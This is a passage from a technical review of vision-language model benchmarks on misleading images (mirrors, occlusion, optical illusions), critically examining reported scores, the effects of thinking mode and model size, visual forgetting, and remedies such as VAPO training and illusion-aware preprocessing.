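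A model can interpret a reflection correctly and still make a poor decision. Yin and colleagues found that even when GPT-5.4 had correctly answered related questions about an object's visibility and position, it got 45% of the questions about reaching or approaching that object wrong. When the models had to choose how to move, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 39.6% of cases, and none of the other nine models was right in more than 15%. A developer who wants a robot to move safely around mirrors should therefore test its choice of movements as well as its descriptions of the room.

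Five models were tested with mirrors on both MVI-Bench and MIRA-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B did worst. A newer model isn't necessarily better with reflections. On MIRA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7 percentage points higher.

### Partly hidden objects

The models got almost the same share of misleading images right for occlusion as for mirrors. The relative drop was smaller for occlusion (38%, compared with 52% for mirrors) because the models made more errors on the normal images in that category. Someone who needs correct answers about partly hidden objects therefore has as much reason to worry as someone whose system will encounter mirrors.

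Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most misleading images right (66%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (55%) and GPT-5 Chat (51%). No other model got more than half right.

Google's models also led on O-Bench, which uses photographs with objects pasted into them. Liu and colleagues tested 22 models on five tasks and averaged each model's accuracies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 62.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash second with 59.6%, while people averaged 89.6% and guessing would give 35%. Because the two tests use different images, Gemini's lead on MVI-Bench is unlikely to be luck.

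The gap between people and models depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Best model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object partly hidden by that one? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 76.9% | 96.7% | 50% |
| What does the whole object look like? | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| What follows from its complete form? | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| How much of it is hidden? | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |

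Many models scored close to 50% on the second question, the score expected from guessing. They were also more likely to miss a hidden part than to report one that wasn't there. Most open models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as partly hidden. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it in 61% of cases.

Such a model tends to treat the visible part of an object as the whole, which could explain many wrong counts. Only two of the 22 models correctly answered that the partly hidden truck mentioned earlier had twelve tyres.

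O-Bench has no normal images, but Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting results for different degrees of occlusion. When less than a fifth of the object was hidden, the models chose the right description of the whole object 57.3% of the time on average. When at least 40% was hidden, they did so only 36.8% of the time. Occlusion is the most obvious explanation for the decline, although the two groups of images showed different objects.

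### IllusionReasoning

MVI-Bench's visual illusions produced a 39% average drop. Zhao and colleagues studied a broader range of illusions in *IllusionReasoning*, which contains 650 unedited photographs and more than 3,000 questions.

Zhao and colleagues found the photographs by searching for real-world optical illusions and removed those that were blurry, irrelevant or restricted by copyright. Three annotators wrote down their first impressions of each image, and an image was kept only if these impressions matched the mistake its uploader had described. This step, which MVI-Bench lacks, is useful because it shows that the images mislead people at first sight. The annotators also verified what each photograph actually shows.

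There are three types of question, in a ratio of about 2:2:1:

- Detection questions ask for a yes or no, such as whether there is a real convertible in the scene.
- Description questions ask about a particular detail or for a summary of the image.
- Reasoning questions tell the model what people think they see and what is really there, then ask it to explain the difference.

Models answered in their own words, so Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the correct one. On a random sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human judges in 99% of cases. However, if the sample had the same mix of questions as the test, about 80 of the 200 were yes/no questions, where agreement is easy. The grading instructions were also lenient, because an answer that gave several explanations for an illusion counted as correct if one of them was right.

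With thinking mode off, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among 19 models with 61.39%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.22%. Qwen3.5-397B was the best open model with 57.28%. Gemini's lead is too small to mean much, because the 95% margin of error for each model is almost 4 percentage points if we treat the 650 images as independent.

The table shows the two leading models' results by type of question.

| Model | Detection | Description | Reasoning |
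|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The detection results are the weakest, even though the percentages look high. A model could get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing, but it could hardly guess the explanation of an illusion. GLM-4.6V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, got only 47.6% of the detection questions right.

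The type of illusion in a photograph made less difference. Averaged over the 19 models, accuracy ranged from 42% for illusions of shape to 48% for objects that resemble something else. This roughly agrees with MVI-Bench, where models also did better with lookalikes than with partly hidden objects. But IllusionReasoning has no normal images, and the gap of 6 percentage points could come from differences in question difficulty.

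Zhao and colleagues also asked models to describe the photographs, then sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human misperception, the physical facts or neither. Roughly 30–60% matched neither, depending on the model. Most of these left out the part of the image that causes the illusion and mentioned safer details instead. In one example, the model gave both possible readings without choosing between them.

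Such answers would be easy to miss in a multiple-choice test, because the model has to choose one of the options. It hardly matters if a caption for a holiday photograph leaves out a confusing shadow. But a blind person who asks what is ahead needs to know whether the dark patch on the pavement is a hole, and a description of the nearby trees wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training encourages safe descriptions by rewarding models for avoiding errors. They suggest asking about an image's central content during training, so that a model can't score well by avoiding it.

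These scores aren't directly comparable with MVI-Bench's. GPT-5.5's 59% on IllusionReasoning, against GPT-5 Chat's 64% on MVI-Bench's misleading images, doesn't show that the newer model is easier to mislead. In MVI-Bench, a model chooses among four options, while most of IllusionReasoning's questions have no options. A fifth of them tell the model what is really in the picture and ask for an explanation, which tests something other than resistance to a misleading cue.

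The images differ as well. Zhao and colleagues kept photographs that had misled people, whereas Chen and colleagues removed many pairs that were easy for two small models. No model appears in both sets of results, so we can't estimate how much these differences matter. Running GPT-5 Chat on IllusionReasoning or GPT-5.5 on MVI-Bench would be an easy way to find out.

### Larger models and closed models

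Within a family of models, larger ones usually did better on MVI-Bench. These are the results for all misleading images:

| Family | Smallest | Middle sizes | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 41.5% | 7B: 46.0%, 32B: 47.6% | 72B: 57.2% |
| InternVL3 | 2B: 39.6% | 8B: 48.2% | 78B: 56.9% |
| SAIL-VL2 | 2B: 48.2% | none | 8B: 49.2% |

The gains from the smallest to the largest Qwen and InternVL models are far too large to be due to chance. However, the gain from the smallest model to the next in each family is somewhat exaggerated, because the two smallest models helped to filter the images. The two SAIL-VL2 models differ by only six answers out of 624, so we can't tell whether the larger one is better.

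Chen and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't improve steadily with model size in every category. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the 32B model, it fell by one answer for pictures of things, from 65 correct to 64, and by about six answers out of 104 for mirrors. The first decline could easily be chance, and so could the mirror decline unless nearly all the changed answers went in the same direction. With six categories and several pairs of models to compare, a few such declines are likely even if larger models are always slightly better.

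Larger models did not always do better on visual illusions. InternVL3 got 51, 49 and 52 of the 100 misleading images right at its three sizes, so growing from 2 to 78 billion parameters made no visible difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few illusions. However, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 43 with its smallest version to 63 with its largest, the 72B model, which got more illusions right than any closed model. InternVL3's lack of improvement therefore doesn't seem to reflect a general limit on larger models.

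The two tests give different results on whether larger models handle occlusion better. On MVI-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 51 of the 105 misleading images right, while the 32B model got only 32. On O-Bench, which has over 4,500 questions, the 72B model scored slightly lower than the 32B one (47.1% and 48.3%), and InternVL3 also stopped improving between 38B and 78B. Liu and colleagues speculate that the vision encoder limits performance at this size. InternVL3's last clear improvement, from 14B to 38B, came with a much larger encoder as well as a larger language model. A larger language model alone may therefore not solve the problem.

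Zhao and colleagues conclude that size doesn't determine performance on IllusionReasoning. Their results support this across model families, since Qwen3.5-4B scored 51.5% and the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 47.5%. But within the InternVL3.5 family, accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 27.3% for the 1B model to 47.5% for the largest. Size therefore helps when other things are equal, but differences in training can matter more. It makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to try small models from several families before paying for a large one.

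The comparison between open and closed models has a similar complication. On MVI-Bench, the six closed models got 56% of the misleading images right on average, and the 12 open ones got 48%. Chen and colleagues suggest that closed models benefit from better training data and more computing power. But nine of the 12 open models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The three largest present a different picture:

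| Group | Acc_n | Acc_m | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six closed models | 78% | 56% | 28% |
| Three largest open models | 85% | 57% | 32% |
| Nine smaller open models | 80% | 45% | 44% |

The large open models did about as well as the average closed model on misleading images and better on normal ones, which is the only reason their relative drop is larger. The closed group also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worse on misleading images than nine of the 12 open models, so whether a model is closed is a poor guide to how robust it is.

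The best closed models were still ahead. GPT-5 Chat got 398 of the misleading images right and Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model, got 363. This lead of 5.6 percentage points is about twice its standard error, even if we ignore that both models answered the same questions, so it is probably real. On IllusionReasoning, the best closed model of 2026 leads the best open one by 4.1 points. Both gaps are smaller than the differences among closed models or among open ones, so someone choosing a model can learn more from its results on images from the setting where it will be used than from whether its weights are public.

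## Finding the cause of errors and reducing them

Test scores show where a model makes mistakes but not why. To find the cause, a tester can change one thing, such as how long the model reasons, and see whether the errors disappear. If they do, the change may also be a fix. But the result is good evidence for a cause only if the change couldn't have worked for some other reason, and most changes researchers have tried alter several things at once.

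### Giving the model a description

Chen and colleagues tested whether better perception would make a model more robust. They used caption-assisted inference, in which a VLM describes each image without seeing the question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B then receives the image with this caption added to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on misleading images, with GPT-4.1's own answers for comparison.

| | Pictures of things | Mirrors | Visual illusions | All six categories |
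|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without a caption | 60.75% | 43.72% | 42.00% | 45.99% |
| Qwen with its own caption | 61.68% | 40.38% | 52.00% | 45.99% |
| Qwen with GPT-4.1's caption | 71.96% | 53.85% | 56.00% | 53.85% |
| GPT-4.1 answering by itself | 74.77% | 67.31% | 58.00% | 62.82% |

GPT-4.1's captions increased the number of correct answers from 287 to 336 out of 624. Qwen's own captions made no difference overall, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that perception may be a key factor in robustness.

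However, GPT-4.1's captions may already contain the answers. For example, the caption "A row of stools shaped like mushrooms" resolves the confusion that the image was chosen to cause. Qwen could then copy the answer without perceiving the image any better. On pictures of things and visual illusions, Qwen's accuracy with GPT-4.1's captions came within three percentage points of GPT-4.1's own, as we would expect if Qwen mostly copied.

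A tester could check this by sending Qwen the caption and the question without the image. If it still gets about 54% right, it is answering from the captions rather than the image. The tester could also edit the captions to mention the legs and the flat tops without using the word "stool". If the gain remains, Qwen can draw the right conclusion from visual details once it has them, which would be much better evidence that it was missing those details before.

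Visual illusions are a partial exception to the pattern. Qwen's own captions account for 10 of the 14 points gained on them, so a better view of the image can't be the main reason for the gain. Writing a description may have made the model use information it already had. With only 100 images, though, part of the gain could be luck.

Chen and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-VL improves with size even though its vision encoder stays the same. Accuracy on misleading images was 11 points higher for the 72B model than for the 7B model, a larger gain than GPT-4.1's captions produced. The language model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the encoder, unless training the sizes separately also changed how well each encoder works.

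### Thinking mode on MVI-Bench

If a model has the right information but draws the wrong conclusion, more reasoning should help. Chen and colleagues compared four pairs of models with and without thinking mode. The table shows the change in accuracy on misleading images, in percentage points.

| Without thinking → with thinking | Resemblance | Pictures of things | Materials | Mirrors | Occlusion | Illusions | All |
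|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both modes | +2.9 | +23.4 | +9.7 | +26.9 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +11.06 |
| SAIL-VL2-8B, both modes | −7.6 | −8.4 | +8.7 | +7.7 | −3.8 | +2.0 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 Chat → GPT-5 thinking | −2.9 | +3.7 | +7.8 | −12.5 | +3.8 | +4.0 | +0.64 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B → QVQ-72B-Preview | −14.3 | −2.8 | +8.7 | +4.8 | −19.0 | −16.0 | −6.41 |

Only the first two rows have the same model name in both modes. QVQ-72B-Preview was trained differently from Qwen2-VL-72B, so its lower score could come from that training rather than from the reasoning it writes before answering. The same uncertainty applies to the two GPT-5 models. Chen and colleagues also refer to a "long-thinking" variant of SAIL-VL2, so even its two results may come from different weights.

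Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the cleanest comparison. It improved a lot, getting 69 more answers right, 53 of them about mirrors and pictures of things. SAIL-VL2-8B got seven fewer answers right overall, but it had gains and losses of about eight points in individual categories.

Accuracy on materials rose by 8–10 points in all four comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning makes models examine fine details, which helps with materials but can lead them to wrong answers on other questions. In their example, SAIL-VL2 was asked to count the balloons in a girl's hand. It answered six without thinking, which was apparently correct, but with thinking it listed five colours and concluded there were five balloons.

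Chen and colleagues don't report the thinking models' accuracy on normal images, so we can't tell whether thinking made Gemini less vulnerable to misleading cues or simply better at the questions. Without thinking, Gemini answered only 72% of the mirror questions on normal images correctly, so thinking could have substantially improved its accuracy on those too.

### Thinking about illusions

Hou and colleagues told two models to think step by step on VIA-Bench, their test of illusions and anomalies. They also ran two InternVL3.5 models with and without thinking mode. Each of the four comparisons is between results for the same model name. The last column leaves out the questions about motion illusions, which models can often answer without the image.

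| Model and change | Average before → after | Without motion illusions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 55.0% → 54.9% | 56.7% → 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step-by-step prompt | 48.0% → 49.0% | 41.8% → 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking mode | 52.7% → 52.9% | 46.7% → 44.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, thinking mode | 37.4% → 37.6% | 43.9% → 41.2% |

The step-by-step prompt improved Qwen's accuracy on motion illusions from 79% to 94%, but Hou and colleagues found that this gain relied on the assumption that images are static. None of the four models improved on the other classes. The declines in accuracy are less certain because InternVL's longer replies are harder to score. The 8B model's decline disappears if we count only the answers found by pattern matching.

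In a second version of the prompt, Hou and colleagues gave the models detailed instructions to inspect the image and compare every option with it. This didn't help either, but it was a poor test of written reasoning. The prompt ended by asking only for the final letter, so Qwen may never have written out any steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons out of view, which could also explain why neither prompt changed its results much.

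Hou and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and concluded that most errors began with a misperception that later steps justified instead of correcting. For example, InternVL3.5-8B failed to find the number in a plate of coloured dots like those used to test for colour blindness. It then considered whether the dots' sizes stood for digits or their colours for keys on a phone, and finally chose "Not Sure". More reasoning of this kind couldn't have recovered the number, because the model hadn't perceived it.

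Zhao and colleagues provide a larger comparison, with seven newer models in both modes on IllusionReasoning, their test of illusions in photographs. These are the changes from thinking, again in percentage points:

| Model | Detecting | Describing | Explaining | Choosing two causes from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.6 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +2.7 |
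| Seed-2.0 | +4.3 | +2.7 | +9.4 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | +4.9 | +3.8 | +4.2 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −3.3 | +2.6 | +4.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −3.6 | +2.3 | +9.1 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −1.2 | +1.9 | +8.3 | −5.2 |

All seven models got better at explaining illusions. These questions state what is really in the picture, so the result fits the view that thinking helps most when perception isn't the obstacle. But the lenient grading may exaggerate the gain, because a thinking model that offers more explanations has more chances to include the right one.

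With thinking mode on, every model improved at description, but the three Qwen models got worse at detection, so Zhao and colleagues are right to call the effect unstable only for detection. The three closed models also got better at choosing causes from a list, while the four open ones got worse. The paper's conclusion that models choose causes better without thinking therefore holds only for the open models. Results on MVI-Bench split similarly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash benefiting from thinking and the two open models not. Differences in training are the most likely reason, so developers should test thinking mode on the model they plan to use instead of relying on an average across models.

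### Visual forgetting

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, offer an explanation for why reasoning sometimes reduces accuracy. As a model writes more text, its next words depend more on that text and less on the image, an effect they call visual forgetting. In the balloon example, the model would have continued reasoning from its list of colours without returning to the picture.

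One study interrupted three open reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

GPT-5 then sorted the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% to perception, 33% to logic, and the rest to missing or false knowledge. Tian and colleagues report that stopping earlier could have avoided 32%. This is apparently a share of all errors, which would make it more than half of the perception errors.

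This figure is too generous as an estimate of what early stopping could achieve. An error counts as recoverable if the model gives the correct answer at any earlier point. If a model guessed independently among four options at ten points, it would be right at least once in

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 94%

of cases. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is loose. A stricter test would fix the stopping point in advance and also count the correct answers that early stopping loses.

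They also measured attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The share of attention on the image fell to almost nothing as the reasoning got longer. Some of this decline would happen even if the model gave every token equal attention. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 91% of the attention, but after another 2,000 tokens of reasoning it would get only 32%.

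Two interventions by Tian and colleagues provide better evidence. In one, they inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, and in the other they inserted sentences such as "I have to look back". Both increased attention to the image and reduced the loss of accuracy late in the reasoning. Showing the image again worked better, raising final accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning.

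These results support visual forgetting as one cause of errors, but a gain of 1.5 points is too small to support Tian and colleagues' claim that it is the fundamental cause. A second copy of the image also gives the model more computation and lets it process the image in light of its earlier reasoning. Inserting an unrelated image of the same size would control for the extra computation.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they are based on. The reasoning models did worse on perception at both sizes, 3B and 7B. The paper attributes this to reasoning itself because the deficit doesn't depend on size. But the reasoning models also had extra training, which may have damaged their perception whether or not they write long answers. Asking the same reasoning models to answer immediately, as Tian and colleagues did with theirs, would separate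 the two explanations.

### Masking a suspected cue

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues examined cases in which a model answered correctly for the misleading image but not for the normal one, such as the photograph in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B seemed to count a receipt as a book. To find out which part of the image had influenced the answer, they calculated

relative attention = attention for this question / attention for a request to describe the image

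The division removes the model's general preference for certain regions. Suppose the receipt gets 6% of the attention for the question and 2% for the description, while a bright lamp gets 10% for both. The receipt's relative attention is 6/2 = 3 and the lamp's is 10/10 = 1, so the receipt ranks higher even though the lamp gets more attention in total.

Attention alone doesn't show that a region affected the answer, so Chen and colleagues masked the receipt and asked again. The model no longer answered "two". This is good evidence that the correct answer for this photograph depended on the receipt, but weaker evidence that the model had mistaken the receipt for a book, because a mask also adds a strange patch to the image and may change how the model interprets whatever is next to it.

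Masking other regions of the same size would be a simple control. If those masks rarely change the answer, the answer depends on the receipt in particular. A tester could also replace the receipt with more of the table's surface, which avoids the unnatural patch that a mask leaves, or take new photographs of a single book with a receipt next to it and see whether the count goes up.

Chen and colleagues attribute these counterintuitive cases in general to accidental associations of this kind. But their only example is the photograph with the receipt, which shows that such errors exist. They don't report how often masking changed the answer in the other cases, so we don't know how common these errors are. Some of the cases may be lucky guesses.

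### Training models to use the image

Chen and colleagues suspect that models learn such shortcuts because training usually rewards only the final answer. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four answers are correct and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The answer "two books" gets the same advantage whether the model recognised both books or counted a receipt as one of them.

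Tian and colleagues changed this reward to reduce visual forgetting. Their method, vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO), works as follows:

1. It generates true and false claims about details of each training image.
2. It inserts these claims at several points in the model's reasoning.
3. The model judges whether each claim is true.
4. The combined score becomes part of the reward, along with the correctness and format of the final answer.

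A model that loses track of the image should misjudge the later claims and receive a lower reward. Tian and colleagues report average gains of 2–4% over strong competing models on established benchmarks. This is encouraging, but an average over general benchmarks doesn't show whether the training made misleading images less harmful. To show that, they would need to test matched pairs of normal and misleading images before and after training, and report the results for each type separately.

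The normal images are important because training can also teach a model to distrust what it sees. If it trains on many photographs of fake cars, it may start to call real ones fake. Suppose misleading images make up 5% of what a system encounters and training raises accuracy on them by 10 points. The training reduces overall accuracy if it costs more than

0.05 × 10 / 0.95 = 0.53 points

on the normal images. A test would need thousands of normal images to detect such a small loss reliably.

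Suitable training data is also scarce. Zhao and colleagues say their 650 photographs are too few to train on, and training on them would spoil them as a test. Edited pairs are easier to produce in large numbers, but both kinds of image would have to be edited, or the model could learn to recognise editing instead.

### Changing the image before the model sees it

The DataCV 2026 challenge, a competition at the computer-vision conference CVPR, focused on remedies that require no training. Its first task used Sun and colleagues' altered illusions, for which the textbook answer is wrong. Models answered yes or no, and their score was the average of their accuracy on original and altered images, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The organisers banned programs that calculate the answer by measuring the picture.

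Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.48% accuracy on 630 images with Claude Opus 4.6. Their program uses keywords in the question, such as "parallel" or "color", to pick one of seven illusion types, then processes the image to suit that type. To compare two circles, for example, it removes their surroundings, mirrors one half of the picture and lays it over the other. If the circles differ in size, a ring appears at the edge. The prompt explains what to look for, and the program takes the majority of five answers.

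The system got 98.57% of the original illusions right and 82.38% of the altered ones, a much more balanced result than Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5, which nearly always gave the textbook answer. Their explanation is that processing stops the model from recognising the famous figure, so it has to compare the shapes. But the processing also makes the comparison far easier, since finding a ring takes less precision than judging the sizes of two separate circles. The result doesn't show which effect mattered more.

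It is also hard to tell how much each part of the system contributed. A basic version scored 56.67%, and better image processing raised this to 73.10%. The last 17 points came from new prompts and voting, which Zha and colleagues added at the same time. In a separate comparison, voting over five answers improved accuracy by 3.4 points over a single answer, so the prompts probably contributed more. But in one prompt, they told the model to call the Müller-Lyer lines equal unless the difference was dramatic. This instruction can raise the score by changing the model's preferred answer, without making it better at comparing lines.

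Zha and colleagues' comparison with simpler methods is unreliable. They say they tested all the methods on the same 63 images, where their system got 98.41% right. But the other methods' scores, from 62.75% to 74.51%, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 51 images, not 63. The sample also seems unusually easy, because the basic version scored 77.77% on it and only 56.67% on the official test.

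*Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) entered the same task using only prompts. They told the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the target from its background, and to consider other interpretations before answering. The model scored 69.05% overall, with 67.62% on altered images and 70.48% on originals. The similar scores on both sets are a good sign, but the paper doesn't report the model's score without these instructions, so we can't tell how much they helped.

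Both teams say they came second. In Guo and colleagues' ranking, the winner scored 71.67%, far below the 90.48% that Zha and colleagues report. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so it is best not to draw conclusions from the placings.

### Tools for drawing and cropping

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools instead of a processed image. The models could draw lines and shapes, crop a region or place two crops side by side. For the challenge's second task, which used VIA-Bench, they could also blur the image, add a grid or read the colour of a point. Each tool produced a new copy of the image, so the models could return to earlier versions. The prompt included a recommended sequence of tools for each type of question.

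Wang and Wang don't report accuracy figures, so their entry can't show whether tools help, but their observations about individual errors are more useful. In questions about whether a line is straight, the model usually drew a correct reference line next to it, yet often called the original line straight even when the two visibly diverged. Wang and Wang conclude that the model's expectations about the illusion overrode the evidence it had.

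This is plausible, particularly because the models tended strongly to answer "yes" to every illusion. But placing a reference line at the right height takes less precision than detecting a slight bend in the line beside it. A better test would erase the background that creates the illusion and show the model the same two lines. If it then detects the bend, prior knowledge is the likely cause of the error. If it still answers that the line is straight, it probably couldn't perceive the difference.

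Another example is less convincing. The tool returned two shades of grey, 143 and 144 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the model called them effectively the same. Wang and Wang treat this as a failure to act on the evidence, but they also found that image compression can create small colour differences between originally identical areas. Ignoring a difference of one step may be sensible, so the question has to specify how large a difference counts.

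### From known illusions to everyday images

Zha and colleagues' method depends on knowing the type of illusion in advance. In the challenge, keywords in the question identify it. If the image showed a room with a mirror, the question "How many people are in the room?" would contain none of these keywords. The program would then fall back on adding a grid and increasing the contrast, neither of which removes a reflection. Even if the program were told about the mirror, it would still have to locate it, which can be the hardest part. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that natural scenes would need a more flexible approach.

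A wrong guess about the type can also do harm. Suppose the right processing gives 90% accuracy and the wrong one 50%, while the model gets 75% without any processing. If the program identifies the type correctly in 60% of cases, its accuracy is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

so the developer would do slightly better without it. Most everyday images aren't misleading at all, and the program would have to recognise those too.

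General tools such as cropping and enlarging should transfer better, since they can be used on a table top as well as on a drawing. Wang and Wang report that their instructions, developed on one layout of an illusion, also worked on a different layout of the same illusion. A stronger test of transfer would be to develop the instructions without any mirror images, then try them on rooms with mirrors and on the same rooms without mirrors.

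### An order of diagnosis

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new images or access to the model's internals. For a model that calls the stools mushrooms, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Repeat the question with the options in different orders, for both the normal and the misleading image, and read the replies. If the error comes and goes, or also occurs with ordinary stools, the resemblance to mushrooms is probably not the main cause.
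2. In a new conversation, ask about the detail that settles the matter, such as "What is underneath the round tops?" If the model doesn't mention the legs, crop and enlarge that part. A correct answer then suggests that the detail was too small in the original image, and a higher resolution or automatic cropping may help. A wrong answer points to the vision encoder or the connector.
3. If the model does report the legs, add this fact to the original question without naming the object. If the answer changes to "stools", the model can use the detail but didn't do so unprompted, and a prompt that asks for a description first may be enough. If it still answers "mushrooms", prior knowledge or faulty reasoning is more likely.
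4. Turn thinking mode on or off in the same model. If longer reasoning causes the error, try a fixed limit on its length or show the image again before the final answer.
5. If the answer still makes no sense, mask the suspected cue, then mask other regions of the same size for comparison.
6. Test the chosen remedy on new pairs that played no part in the diagnosis, and include scenes that look like tricks but aren't, such as real mushrooms on a forest floor. Compare the gain on misleading images with any loss on the others, weighted by how often the system will encounter each kind.
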